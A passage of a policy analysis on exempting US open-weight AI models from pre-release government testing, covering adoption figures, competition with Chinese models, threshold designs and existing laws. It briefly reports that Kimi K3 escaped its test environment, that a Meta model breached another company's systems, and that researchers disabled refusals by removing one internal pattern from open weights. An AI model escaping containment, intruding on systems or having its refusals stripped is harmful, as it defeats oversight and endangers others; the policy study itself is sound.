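Newer counts also show a Chinese lead but disagree about its size. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, according to Constellation Research, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) ("Hugging Face report: Chinese models lead open-source AI worldwide, 2 to 5 months behind closed models"). That increase is consistent with the 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day that Hugging Face had reported earlier in the year. Because Alibaba's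 August figure is about twice Hugging Face's, comparing one source's count with the other's could give a false impression of rapid growth or decline.

American models compare better on total derivatives than on new ones. Hugging Face counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, and its figures imply about 58,000 of Meta's, which together nearly match Qwen's total. Many of these probably adapt older models, from when Meta's Llama was the usual starting point.

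Fortune reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's so far in 2026, but the Alibaba figure is hard to interpret. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in February, a busy month. Even at that rate, six months of downloads would total only about 0.9 billion. Fortune's figure may include other kinds of models or other download sites.

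Model size matters most for the exemption. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* ("Over seven months, American open models 'copied China's homework'"). No scheme for testing frontier models would cover the small ones. Because the exemption can directly affect only a tiny share of downloads, Qwen's billions of downloads are a poor argument for leaving the next Muse Spark untested.

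Their 1 percent share understates the importance of large models, because one copy at a hosting company can serve thousands of customers. American developers were especially weak in large models in the spring. Of the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion weights in May 2026, eight were Chinese, and the other two were versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024.

Lambert and Brand's data are also mixed on whether adoption brings lasting influence. Meta's models had 37.4 percent of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in January 2025 and none by August. A model that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2 percent by January. People who rent a model by the token evidently switch as soon as they find something better. Those who build on a model seem more loyal. Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives over the following year, although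 their developers released few new models.

### The American suppliers

Amazon's Ergo was the strongest American open model at the start of December, but most of the debate has been about four other companies.

| Developer | Main open model of 2026 | Weights | How the developer hopes to earn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 561 billion | Selling chips |
| Reflection | Beam | 501 billion | A hosted service, and business and government customers |
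| Thinking Machines | Inkling | 952 billion | A service for fine-tuning models |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Mostly advertising, with some license fees |

Nvidia's free models partly serve to advertise the chips they run on. Nvidia's Nemotron ranked sixth on OpenRouter's leaderboard in early October, higher than any other American open model. The next American open model was OpenAI's gpt-oss, at nineteenth (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*).

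Reflection is the company that best fits the White House's hopes. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, Nvidia has invested in it, and in May 2026 it agreed to supply models to the Energy and War departments. But it had never released a model until October, when it previewed its first, Beam, on October 5 and published the weights on October 16.

Beam is a good open model but not the best. In Reflection's own tests, it is competitive with GLM-5.2 and scores 80.1 on a set of command-line tasks, where Kimi K3 scores 88.3, according to *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). Beam did worse in an outside ranking, the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, where it scored 18 and placed eleventh of the twelve open models listed, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch gives Reflection a 5 percent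 chance of having the top open model before 2028.

Reflection's main selling point is efficiency. The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) gives the example of fixing a bug, which costs 3 cents with a model that uses 30,000 tokens at $1 per million, but 2 cents with one that uses 10,000 tokens at $2 per million. Reflection trained Beam with a penalty for unnecessary tokens.

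Thinking Machines expects companies to care more about adapting a model than about having the smartest one. It used data from a Chinese open model, Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its own model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*.

Thinking Machines trained its own model from scratch, but according to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models above 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some were fine-tuned, and others were only compressed or converted to run on particular chips. If an American company publishes an improved GLM-5.2, the model might be reported in the news as an American success but counted as Chinese in the figures on derivatives. It's also unclear whether the export program would accept such a model.

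Meta's own license is one obstacle to the spread of its model abroad. Any company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta to sell access to Muse Spark Open, so a large European hosting company would have to negotiate before offering it. Products built on the model must also display its name. Reflection released Beam under the Apache 2.0 license, which has no such conditions. If the US government wants American models to spread, licenses like Meta's may be as much of an obstacle as a month of testing.

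### What a month's delay would change

Four leading Chinese open models came out over 141 days in 2026, an average of 47 days apart: GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 in September and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. At that pace, the best open model in the world could easily become the second best during a 30-day wait before release.

But this argument applies to a developer at the front, and no American open-weight developer is there yet.

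| Comparison | Days |
|---|---|
| Longest government preview | 30 |
| Average time between the four Chinese releases | 47 |
| Amazon Ergo's lag behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Raschka's measure | 84 |
| Time from GLM-5.2 to Beam, which Reflection considers competitive with it | 122 |

If a review had delayed Beam by the full 30 days, Beam would have arrived five months after GLM-5.2 instead of four. That would have been worse for Reflection, but the exemption didn't affect the other four months.

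At Mozilla's rate, the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, so a rival that gains one extra month can handle tasks about 19 percent longer. With Ergo's 84 days, the figure is about 63 percent. This conversion is rough because Mozilla and Raschka measured different things, but it suggests that a review would widen the gap noticeably without being its main cause.

The delay would often be shorter than 30 days, because developers already leave time between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Reflection previewed Beam 11 days before releasing the weights and was still testing it during that time. Moonshot planned the same interval for Kimi K3. If officials had begun a 30-day review when Reflection previewed Beam, they would have delayed the release by at most 19 days. A developer that sells access first, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2, might lose no time.

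Even Z.ai, which introduced GLM-5.3 in August, didn't publish the weights until September 4, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. The fear that Chinese developers will publish instantly while Americans wait for testers is therefore somewhat exaggerated.

Price is less of a problem than ability. Hosting companies offered Muse Spark Open at $4.25 per million output tokens on its first day. GLM-5.2's list price was $4.40 and the closed Claude Fable 5's was $50, according to 凤凰网. But Meta hasn't published how many tokens Muse Spark Open uses per task, so it may cost more than GLM-5.2 in practice. A review should have little effect on what hosts charge, because it wouldn't change how much computing a model needs.

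A delay would hurt a company like Reflection more directly. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month renting computers from SpaceX. Reflection could use them to train its next model during a review, but it would have to wait another month to find out whether customers wanted the current one.

The best evidence that a delay needn't ruin a model's adoption is gpt-oss, which OpenAI postponed in 2025 for extra safety testing. By May 2026 people had downloaded the larger version 37.8 million times, about six times as often as any other model of similar size. It might have done even better without the delay, but a good model in a size that people want can evidently still become popular after one. OpenRouter's customers also switch models quickly, which suggests that a developer can win them back with a late release.

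### What foreign buyers want

There is little public evidence that foreign buyers want or fear a US government test. Most of what is known about buyers comes from companies, many of them American, which talk mainly about cost and control.

In a September survey that Marshall cites, 23 percent of respondents named price per token as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11 percent in August. Forlini reports that large companies are moving toward open models to keep their data private and control their spending. *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the growing interest in Chinese models to their narrowing gap with American closed models. The White House is therefore trying to win foreign customers for American AI models that are losing customers in the United States.

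Some buyers do care about a model's origin. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* recounts that in the spring of 2025, when Qwen 3 was new, Lambert wrote that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies can't use Chinese models at all. These companies know that a model on their own computers can't send information back to its developer, but without the training data, they can't rule out that it will insert hidden flaws into the code it writes. Foreign buyers could have the same worry about an American model with private training data, and exempting it from testing would not reassure them.

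The EU and Britain have shown through their actions that they want someone to evaluate frontier open models, though neither has asked the American government to do it. The EU's AI Act covers frontier open-source models, so an American developer that offers one in the EU has legal duties that an American exemption cannot remove. The British government tests leading open models itself.

Many governments also worry about depending on the United States. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticized the administration for treating the rest of the world as a market and trying to tie partners into "dependent tech ecosystems". That worry became more concrete in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two Claude models overnight. A ministry in Jakarta that runs Beam on its own computers can't lose it that way. This protection is probably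 the best thing American developers can offer abroad, and it comes from publishing the weights, whether or not anyone tested them first.

#### The NSA's involvement

Exemption might make American open models more appealing to buyers who distrust American intelligence agencies. The NSA sets the scheme's threshold, and a foreign government might dislike the agency having a model for a month before anyone else. The NSA could use that month to find prompts that make the model misbehave, and keep them secret.

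But it can do the same with an exempt model the day after publication, so the exemption only takes away its head start. A developer could also release a digital fingerprint of the weights before the review began, which would let buyers confirm that the published files are identical to the ones it submitted. That would show that nobody had altered the model during the review, but not what the testers had learned. A buyer who avoids companies with ties to the American military already has a reason to avoid Reflection.

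#### A test that buyers could use

Exemption could also deprive American developers of a selling point. A bank in Singapore choosing between Beam and GLM-5.2 might prefer the one that an independent laboratory had examined. CAISI has already published an assessment of GLM-5.2 that includes its weaknesses. If it published comparable assessments of American open models, and the results were good, the developers could cite them to potential customers.

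The present scheme would give developers little to show foreign customers, because the government hasn't promised to publish any results. A developer that could say only that the US government had examined its model, and not what it found, might even put some buyers off. Inclusion would reassure foreign customers only if officials published at least a summary, or if the developer could let a partner such as the British institute confirm the results.

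#### If something goes wrong

A serious incident with an untested American model could put buyers off as well. But on reasonable assumptions, this risk alone is not a strong case for testing. If people would use a model for twelve months before a better one replaced it, a one-month delay would lose about 8 percent of its use. If an incident would halve the model's use, testing would have to lower the chance of an incident by about 17 percentage points to make up for the delay, which is a large reduction for any test to achieve.

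The result changes if the damage spreads to other models. An incident that also halved the use of four other equally popular American models would reduce use five times as much, and testing would only have to lower the chance of such an incident by about 3 percentage points to make up for the delay. If the review ran while the developer was preparing the release, it would add no delay, and any reduction in that chance would be worthwhile. These estimates leave out harm to the incident's victims, and preventing that harm is the main reason for testing.

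Buyers may also be more forgiving than they are in this example. Seven platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, two months after Meta disclosed that its model had breached another company's systems. The breach was fairly minor, so this is weak evidence of how buyers would react to an attack that shut down a hospital.

#### Legal certainty

The exemption should in principle make planning easier. A developer that knows it will face no review can promise foreign customers a release date, and those customers can prepare their own products for the release.

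The exemption hasn't offered much certainty, because officials were already considering a change when they briefed companies on it. A developer with a model due in spring 2027 can't read the current rule or count on it to last. A published rule with a firm 30-day limit might well be more useful to such a developer than a secret exemption.

### Who gains from the exemption

People who study the framework disagree about whether its treatment of open models helps American or Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios there is "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, thought Chinese developers might benefit, though Axios didn't report how.

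It helps to look at who would face a review before release under each policy.

| Policy | American closed frontier models | American open frontier models | Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | No | No | No |
| The exemption as reported in August | Yes | No | No |
| Open models included | Yes | Yes | No |

Chinese developers avoid review in every row, so the exemption doesn't lift any burden from them. They benefit from the scheme itself, because it slows their closed American competitors. Extending it to American open models would slow more competitors and help Chinese developers further. On this count, supporters of the exemption are right that it favors American firms.

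Venkatasubramanian could still be right for another reason. The White House's exemption may make companies more comfortable with open models in general, and the best ones are Chinese. A company looking for the strongest open model will find Kimi, not Beam. The size of this effect depends on whether officials restrict Chinese models separately.

The exemption also moves business between American companies. If a 30-day review makes a closed model less attractive, some of its customers may choose an open one instead, such as the American Muse Spark Open or the Chinese GLM-5.3. The effect on American AI as a whole depends on how those customers divide between American and Chinese models. On OpenRouter, most would probably choose Chinese models, which had more than 70 percent of the open-model tokens there in January.

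Many warnings about competition concern something more drastic than a test. Just Security argues that "shutting down American open-weight development" would redirect the spread of open AI toward Chinese models. A ban very likely would have that effect. RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could hand Chinese rivals a victory abroad, and gave the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 as an example. This warning is more relevant to testing, because officials could put the same pressure on an open-weight developer after a worrying test. But a review that ended on time with no further demands would be a much smaller burden than a ban or release limits.

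Competition with China is therefore a decent argument for keeping reviews short and predictable. It would be a stronger argument for the exemption if an American developer caught up, because a month's delay could then decide who led. But a leading American model would add more danger than one that trails Kimi by three months, which would also strengthen the case for testing it.

### How to measure the effect

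The published adoption figures don't measure the exemption's effect. Lambert and Brand's main results end in March 2026, before Trump signed the order. Hugging Face's later counts don't separate the exemption's effect from that of new models, prices and licenses. Comparing American downloads before and after August would also be misleading, because the exemption removed a burden that developers expected but didn't yet have. No open-weight developer is known to have gone through a review before the exemption.

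Researchers could better measure how review affects the spread of American open models if officials included those models in the testing. They could compare American open models that went through a review with American open models just below the threshold, before and after the change. They could also track Chinese models to see how the whole market was moving. If the reviewed models lost ground to both other groups, the review would be the likely reason.

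They would have to adjust for size and age, because small models get far more downloads and every total grows with time. Lambert and Brand offer a measure that does this:

relative adoption = downloads of the model after t days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size after t days

A score of 1 means that a model is as popular as the tenth most popular model in its size class was at the same age. The larger gpt-oss scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, so its early success lasted. A review that reduced adoption after release should lower this score. Researchers count a model's age from the day of publication, so a review that only delayed the release would leave the score about the same, even if the delay did harm.

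The effect of testing would still be hard to measure in practice. Only a handful of American open models are likely to qualify each year, so one unusually good or bad release could hide the effect. The threshold is also secret, so outsiders wouldn't know which models fell just below it unless the developers told them. They would also need download counts by country, which the current reports don't give.

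A quicker test would be to show purchasing officials in several countries the same description of an American open model, with one line varied at random: no government review, a secret review by US agencies, or a review with published results. If officials told of a secret review were less interested than those told of no review, that would suggest the fear of American intelligence is real. If those told of published results were the most interested, that would suggest exemption is losing American developers customers.

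## How coverage of open-weight models could be drawn

Officials who decide to include open-weight models still have to choose which ones, and their choice could mean testing two a year or fifty. There are five main candidates for a rule:

- Exempt every open-weight model, as the August framework reportedly did.
- Test any model above a single capability threshold, open or closed.
- Use a lower threshold for open models, because nobody can recall them.
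- Judge an open model by its marginal risk, and worry only if it adds to the danger from models people can already download.
- Let the developer widen access in stages, and require evidence before each one.

### A single threshold

The change WIRED reported in August would amount to a single threshold, with participation still voluntary. Dario Amodei wants a mandatory version. In his July post for Anthropic, he called for testing every sufficiently capable model before release, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. The tests would cover hacking, biological risks and alignment risks (a model pursuing something other than what its developer intended). He also welcomed industry proposals that would ignore a model's country of origin and exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

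Amodei offered this as an alternative to banning American companies from using Chinese open models, which officials were reportedly considering. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

His proposal covers two kinds of danger that the US scheme doesn't use to select models. But the post doesn't define "sufficiently capable" or specify what should happen to a model that does badly on the test. If the developer could still publish the model, the proposal would require testing but wouldn't restrict release.

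MacCarthy also wants one rule for open and closed models, because they can go wrong in the same ways. One of his examples is Kimi K3, which security researchers say escaped from its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

Any threshold needs a measure of capability. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. This measure is crude because training methods improve, so the same amount of computing produces a better model every year. Trump's June order relies instead on a secret hacking benchmark. The benchmark is closer to the danger, but officials have to run it on a model to find out whether the model meets the threshold for testing. They could start with a short screening test and fully review only models that score near or above the threshold.

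### A lower threshold for open models

A single threshold treats a model that its developer can withdraw the same as one that nobody can. The formula for the value of a test gives a rough idea of how much lower the threshold for open models should be. Setting the value to zero and solving for p gives the smallest chance of danger at which a test is worth running:

p = (f·B + d) / (s·L + f·B)

This example uses the same invented numbers as before, with f·B = 0.5, d = 0.2 and s = 0.8. If a dangerous open model causes a loss of 1,000 units because nobody can recall it, testing is worthwhile once the chance of danger reaches 0.09 percent. If recalling a closed model cuts the loss to 100 units, the chance has to reach 0.87 percent. So an open model is worth testing at about a tenth of the chance of danger that would justify testing a closed one.

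To turn this into a threshold, suppose the chance of danger doubles with every 5 points on a 100-point test. A tenfold difference is then 5 × log₂(10), or about 17 points. If the threshold for closed models were 70, the one for open models would be 53.

But L varies between open models. If people can already download a model that scores 66, another that scores 55 adds very little danger. Reviewing it would achieve almost nothing and would delay its developer, often a small company that is least able to absorb the delay. A much lower threshold makes sense mainly where no comparable open model exists, which isn't the case for hacking now but might be for biology one day.

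A lower threshold also has to apply when the developer publishes the weights, not just when it launches the model. Otherwise a developer could launch a model as a closed service, stay below the higher threshold, and publish the weights two months later without a review.

### Judging what a release adds

Thinking Machines used marginal risk to decide whether to publish Inkling. The company compared it with existing open models and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of running and customizing it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. This matters because a model that is no more capable than its rivals can still make their abilities available to many more people.

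Marginal risk is a poor way to choose which models to test, because nobody knows how much risk a model adds until someone has tested it. Officials could instead use a threshold to choose the models, then use marginal risk to decide what to do about the results, a purpose it suits better.

Judging models by marginal risk also gives developers a reason to wait. A developer whose model would add risk in March can hold it until a rival publishes a similar one in April, then argue that its own adds none. OpenAI didn't plan this with gpt-oss, but it did benefit from two Chinese releases during its assessment.

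### Widening access in stages

Under the other rules, officials mostly decide whether to review a model. Staged release is about how much access people should have to it at a given time. Thinking Machines describes several steps between a private model and published weights:

1. Defenders use the model through a monitored service and fix what it finds.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the company's computers.
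3. Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings.
4. The public uses a monitored service, and the company watches for misuse.
5. The company publishes the weights.

The company doesn't insist on this order. Letting researchers look inside models has taught them a lot about how safeguards fail. For example, researchers who had the weights of open models found that they could switch off a model's refusals by removing a single pattern from its internal calculations, which outside users of a closed service couldn't have discovered.

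Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, but they put the burden of proof on the developer. A frontier model above set safety thresholds would stay restricted until there was credible evidence that its risks were manageable. They suggest the developer could make a "safety case", a structured argument that lists specific claims about a model's safety and the evidence for each. They accept that some future models may never be safe enough to publish.

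One interim proposal would let credentialed researchers download a restricted model, as approved scientists can get medical data from the UK Biobank. This seems a weak point, because one leaked copy of the weights is enough to make the model public. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who had applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Hosted fine-tuning is safer, because the weights never leave the company's computers.

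Nobody has worked out what evidence should justify moving a model from one release stage to the next. Thinking Machines says it hasn't decided this, how to measure whether defenders are ready, or which new findings should halt a release, though it plans to publish a fuller framework. Until somebody settles these questions, a developer can describe almost any schedule as a staged release.

The US scheme already has the beginnings of a staged release, since the government and trusted partners get a model before everyone else. Officials could adapt it to open models by testing twice, once before the developer sells access and again before it publishes the weights. For the second test, they would have records of how customers had used and misused the model. Releasing a model in these two stages needn't take long, since Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 within five weeks of introducing it.

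### Six models under the five rules

Six hypothetical models show where the rules give different results. Each has a score out of 100 for dangerous ability, measured after testers removed its safeguards. The single threshold is 70, and the lower threshold for open models is 53. The best model already available to download scores 66 and needs a rack of expensive chips. Under the marginal-risk rule, officials act if a new model scores more than 5 points above this model, or if it scores about the same and is far cheaper to run.

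| Invented model | Score | Open models exempt | Single threshold | Lower threshold for open | Marginal risk | Staged release, for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model | 85 | Review | Review | Review | Review | Monitored service |
| Leading open model | 78 | None | Review | Review | Review | Monitored service |
| Trailing open model | 62 | None | None | Review | None | Published weights |
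| Compact open model that runs on one computer | 66 | None | None | Review | Review | Hosted fine-tuning |
| Trailing model, fine-tuned for hacking and published by another company | 74 | None | Review | Review | Review | Vetted defenders |
| Small open model | 25 | None | None | None | None | Published weights |

None of the five rules covers the small model, and models like it make up the great majority of downloads. The rules also all treat the leading closed model the same way.

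The exemption is the only one of the five rules that would leave the leading open model untested. Someone who accepts any of the other four but still favors the exemption has to justify leaving this model out, and competition with China is probably the best reason.

The trailing open model is most like Amazon's Ergo. It would go to review only under the lower threshold, and officials would learn little because a stronger model is already public. The compact model is a harder case because its score falls below the single threshold, but it gives people with one computer an ability that used to require a rack of chips. A purely technical score would not reflect that unless officials adjusted it for the cost of running the model.

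Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that scores 80, a week before the leading open model is due. The American model would then no longer need attention under the marginal-risk rule, even though it hasn't changed. It would still need attention under both thresholds. The thresholds are better for measuring how dangerous open models have become in total, while marginal risk is better for deciding whether to hold back a particular model.

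### What existing law requires

The European Union, California and New York all have laws that apply to frontier models. None exempts a frontier model because its weights are open, or requires its developer to submit it to the government for routine testing before release.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licenses that restrict large users. Muse Spark Open probably wouldn't qualify, because Meta requires a separate agreement from bigger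 companies that sell access to it.

The exemption ends once a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models that took fewer. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU, so they would apply to Moonshot if it offered Kimi there as a download.

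The developer does most of this testing. But under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do it, if the developer's information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the weights have been published, a recall could only remove the developer's own copy.

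A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because open-weight developers can't easily monitor misuse after release. Özcan and colleagues also worried that Europe might end up with two tiers, where closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones get very little. The August exemption created this kind of two-tier system in the United States.

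California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the law's definition includes making a model available for other people to modify or copy. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

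SB 53 also has an unusually strict baseline for marginal risk. When a developer assesses catastrophic risk, it can disregard information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. An open-weight developer therefore can't dismiss a danger because another model, such as Kimi, gives the same answer. At least for information, this keeps the baseline from rising with every model release.

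New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York dropped that ban when it rewrote the law to follow California's.

| Law | Computing threshold | What openness changes | Testing by the developer | Testing by government |
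|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ calculations | Fewer duties, but only without systemic risk | Required above the threshold | Possible, but not routine |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations | Nothing | The developer must publish its approach and, if large, summarize the results | No |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ calculations | Nothing | Similar to California's | No |

The tenfold gap between the thresholds could easily decide whether a leading American open model is covered. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

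calculations = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses only about 42 billion of them for each token, going by the file name of Unsloth's copy. A model that uses that many weights per token reaches the European threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a large model in 2026. Reaching the American threshold would take about 400 trillion tokens, which is not a plausible amount. Later stages of training add to the total computation, but probably don't increase it tenfold. Both state laws may well therefore exclude one of the strongest American open models, while a threshold based on measured hacking ability could include it.

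### Developers who will not volunteer

A voluntary scheme is of little use with a company that has no reason to please the US government, and a mandatory one can be hard to enforce against a company with no American office. Both problems apply mainly to Chinese developers, who make the best open models.

The government can at least test their models after release, and CAISI already does. It can start earlier when a developer sells access before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. It can use the results to warn defenders and hosting companies, but not to delay publication.

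Under procurement rules, the government could refuse to buy any product built on a model that CAISI hadn't tested or that did badly in testing. Testers wouldn't need the developer's help, because the weights are public. The rule would affect every contractor that wanted federal business, but a private company with no government contracts could ignore it. According to Axios, limits of this kind were still under negotiation in August.

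Limits on hosting would reach further. The order the administration considered in 2025 would have required American hosts to guarantee the security of Chinese models. No engineer could honestly give that guarantee for any large model, Chinese or American, so cautious companies would have treated the order as a ban. A milder version could require hosts to wait for CAISI's results, keep filters on, and check who was renting large amounts of computing power. Neither version would affect people who run a model on their own machines.

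The Commerce Department's Entity List is poorly suited to restricting American use of foreign models because it mainly controls exports, not imports. Companies need a license to export American goods, software or technology to anyone on the list. Axios described this as effectively cutting off American access to a listed company's models. However, the department listed Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, in January 2025, and eighteen months later Hugging Face was using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.

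Supply-chain rules cover what Americans import. The Commerce Department used them in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could try something similar with a Chinese model, though a ban would be harder to enforce on a free download than on a product that a company sells.

As of August 5, the administration was only considering the hosting order, new Entity List restrictions, supply-chain limits and an official advisory against Chinese models. In November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Amodei considers chip controls the most direct way to keep Chinese models behind American ones. These controls might slow the development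 of the next Kimi model, but they do not test how dangerous it is.

### Making market access depend on testing

MacCarthy wants to go further than any of these measures. He would require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules before it could enter the US market. A dangerous model that failed its assessment would be illegal in the United States.

The usual objection is that such a ban would be useless. Once a developer publishes weights, copies spread around the world within minutes. American companies and researchers would obey the ban, but "bad actors abroad would simply download them", as the AI reporter Tony Peng writes in a passage MacCarthy quotes.

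MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things criminals can still get, including guns and child sexual abuse images, and that the bans still do some good. He also doubts that a banned model would be so easy to use. Most people would have to download it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Outlawing the model would push it onto the dark web, where ordinary companies and casual users don't go.

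The comparison with guns is weak because nobody can copy a gun for free. Illegal images are a closer comparison, since they are also files that people can copy endlessly, and bans on them clearly reduce supply without ending it. Size also supports MacCarthy's case, because a model that takes up more than a terabyte and needs a rack of chips is much harder to use in secret than a photograph.

Whether such a ban does more good than harm depends on whom it stops. If it prevents a share x of the harmful use and a share y of the lawful use, it is worthwhile when

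x·H > y·B

Here H is the harm the model would do and B is its benefit, each compared with the next-best model people would switch to. Suppose the ban stops 95 percent of lawful use but only 40 percent of harmful use, because casual criminals give up and serious ones don't. H would then have to be about 2.4 times B for the ban to do more good than harm. A model that is slightly better than its rivals at everything would probably not meet that condition. A model that gave real help with a pandemic virus would meet it easily, even if only a few attackers gave up.

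Peng's objection is therefore strong against a broad ban on Chinese models but fairly weak against a narrow ban on a model that has failed a serious test. Amodei's point that attackers are rarely legitimate businesses is also mostly about broad bans. But a narrow ban wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded gang, and MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach companies, customers and data centers abroad.

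Conditional access might do more good before publication than after it. A Chinese developer that wants American hosts to offer its model on the day of release would have a reason to submit it for testing, though it is hard to say how strong a reason. The developer may earn little from copies that other companies host, and it would have to give an unreleased model to testers who work with American intelligence agencies. Many developers would probably rather lose some American users. They would find it easier to agree to a test by their own government, using methods that both countries accept.

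### The talks with China

MacCarthy hoped that the AI talks planned for September 2026 would begin that kind of cooperation. He thought the US would have more leverage if it made access to its market conditional, and that exempting open models gave up this leverage. The exemption would also put American negotiators in the awkward position of asking China to test the same kind of model that they exempt at home.

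Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Roytburg (2026) described the talks in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* as the countries' first AI dialogue and pointed out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time.

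Trump and Xi Jinping then ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that both governments did confirm the channel for AI incidents and scheduled another AI dialogue for November.

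The November meeting briefly looked more relevant to testing, because Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when the leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control. The main result Bessent announced, in an interview afterwards, was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them.

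The United States and China have not publicly agreed to test each other's models or to hold any back. Even exchanging testing methods would help, because American officials can't rely on a Chinese test of the next Kimi unless they know how it was done. Amodei argues that testing must be global to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and by then the weights may already be public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

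### When an exempt model changes

Xinhua reported in August that exempt open models might face review after a breakthrough in capability, but it didn't explain what would count as a breakthrough. Published weights don't improve by themselves, so three events could lead to a later review, and each needs its own trigger.

The simplest case is a new version from the developer, because the developer can still choose whether to publish the new weights. A score above the threshold could trigger another full review, as could a large enough gain since the last one.

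Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model at the European threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. On rented chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, this would take 2.3 million chip-hours and cost around $4.6 million at $2 an hour.

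That trigger is far too high for this purpose. A security firm could spend a few hundred thousand dollars training a model to hack and stay well below it, and so could many of the attackers OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss. California's law also counts fine-tuning toward its threshold, but it doesn't make clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the computing the original developer used. If so, a student who makes a trivial change to a very large model could count as a frontier developer under the law.

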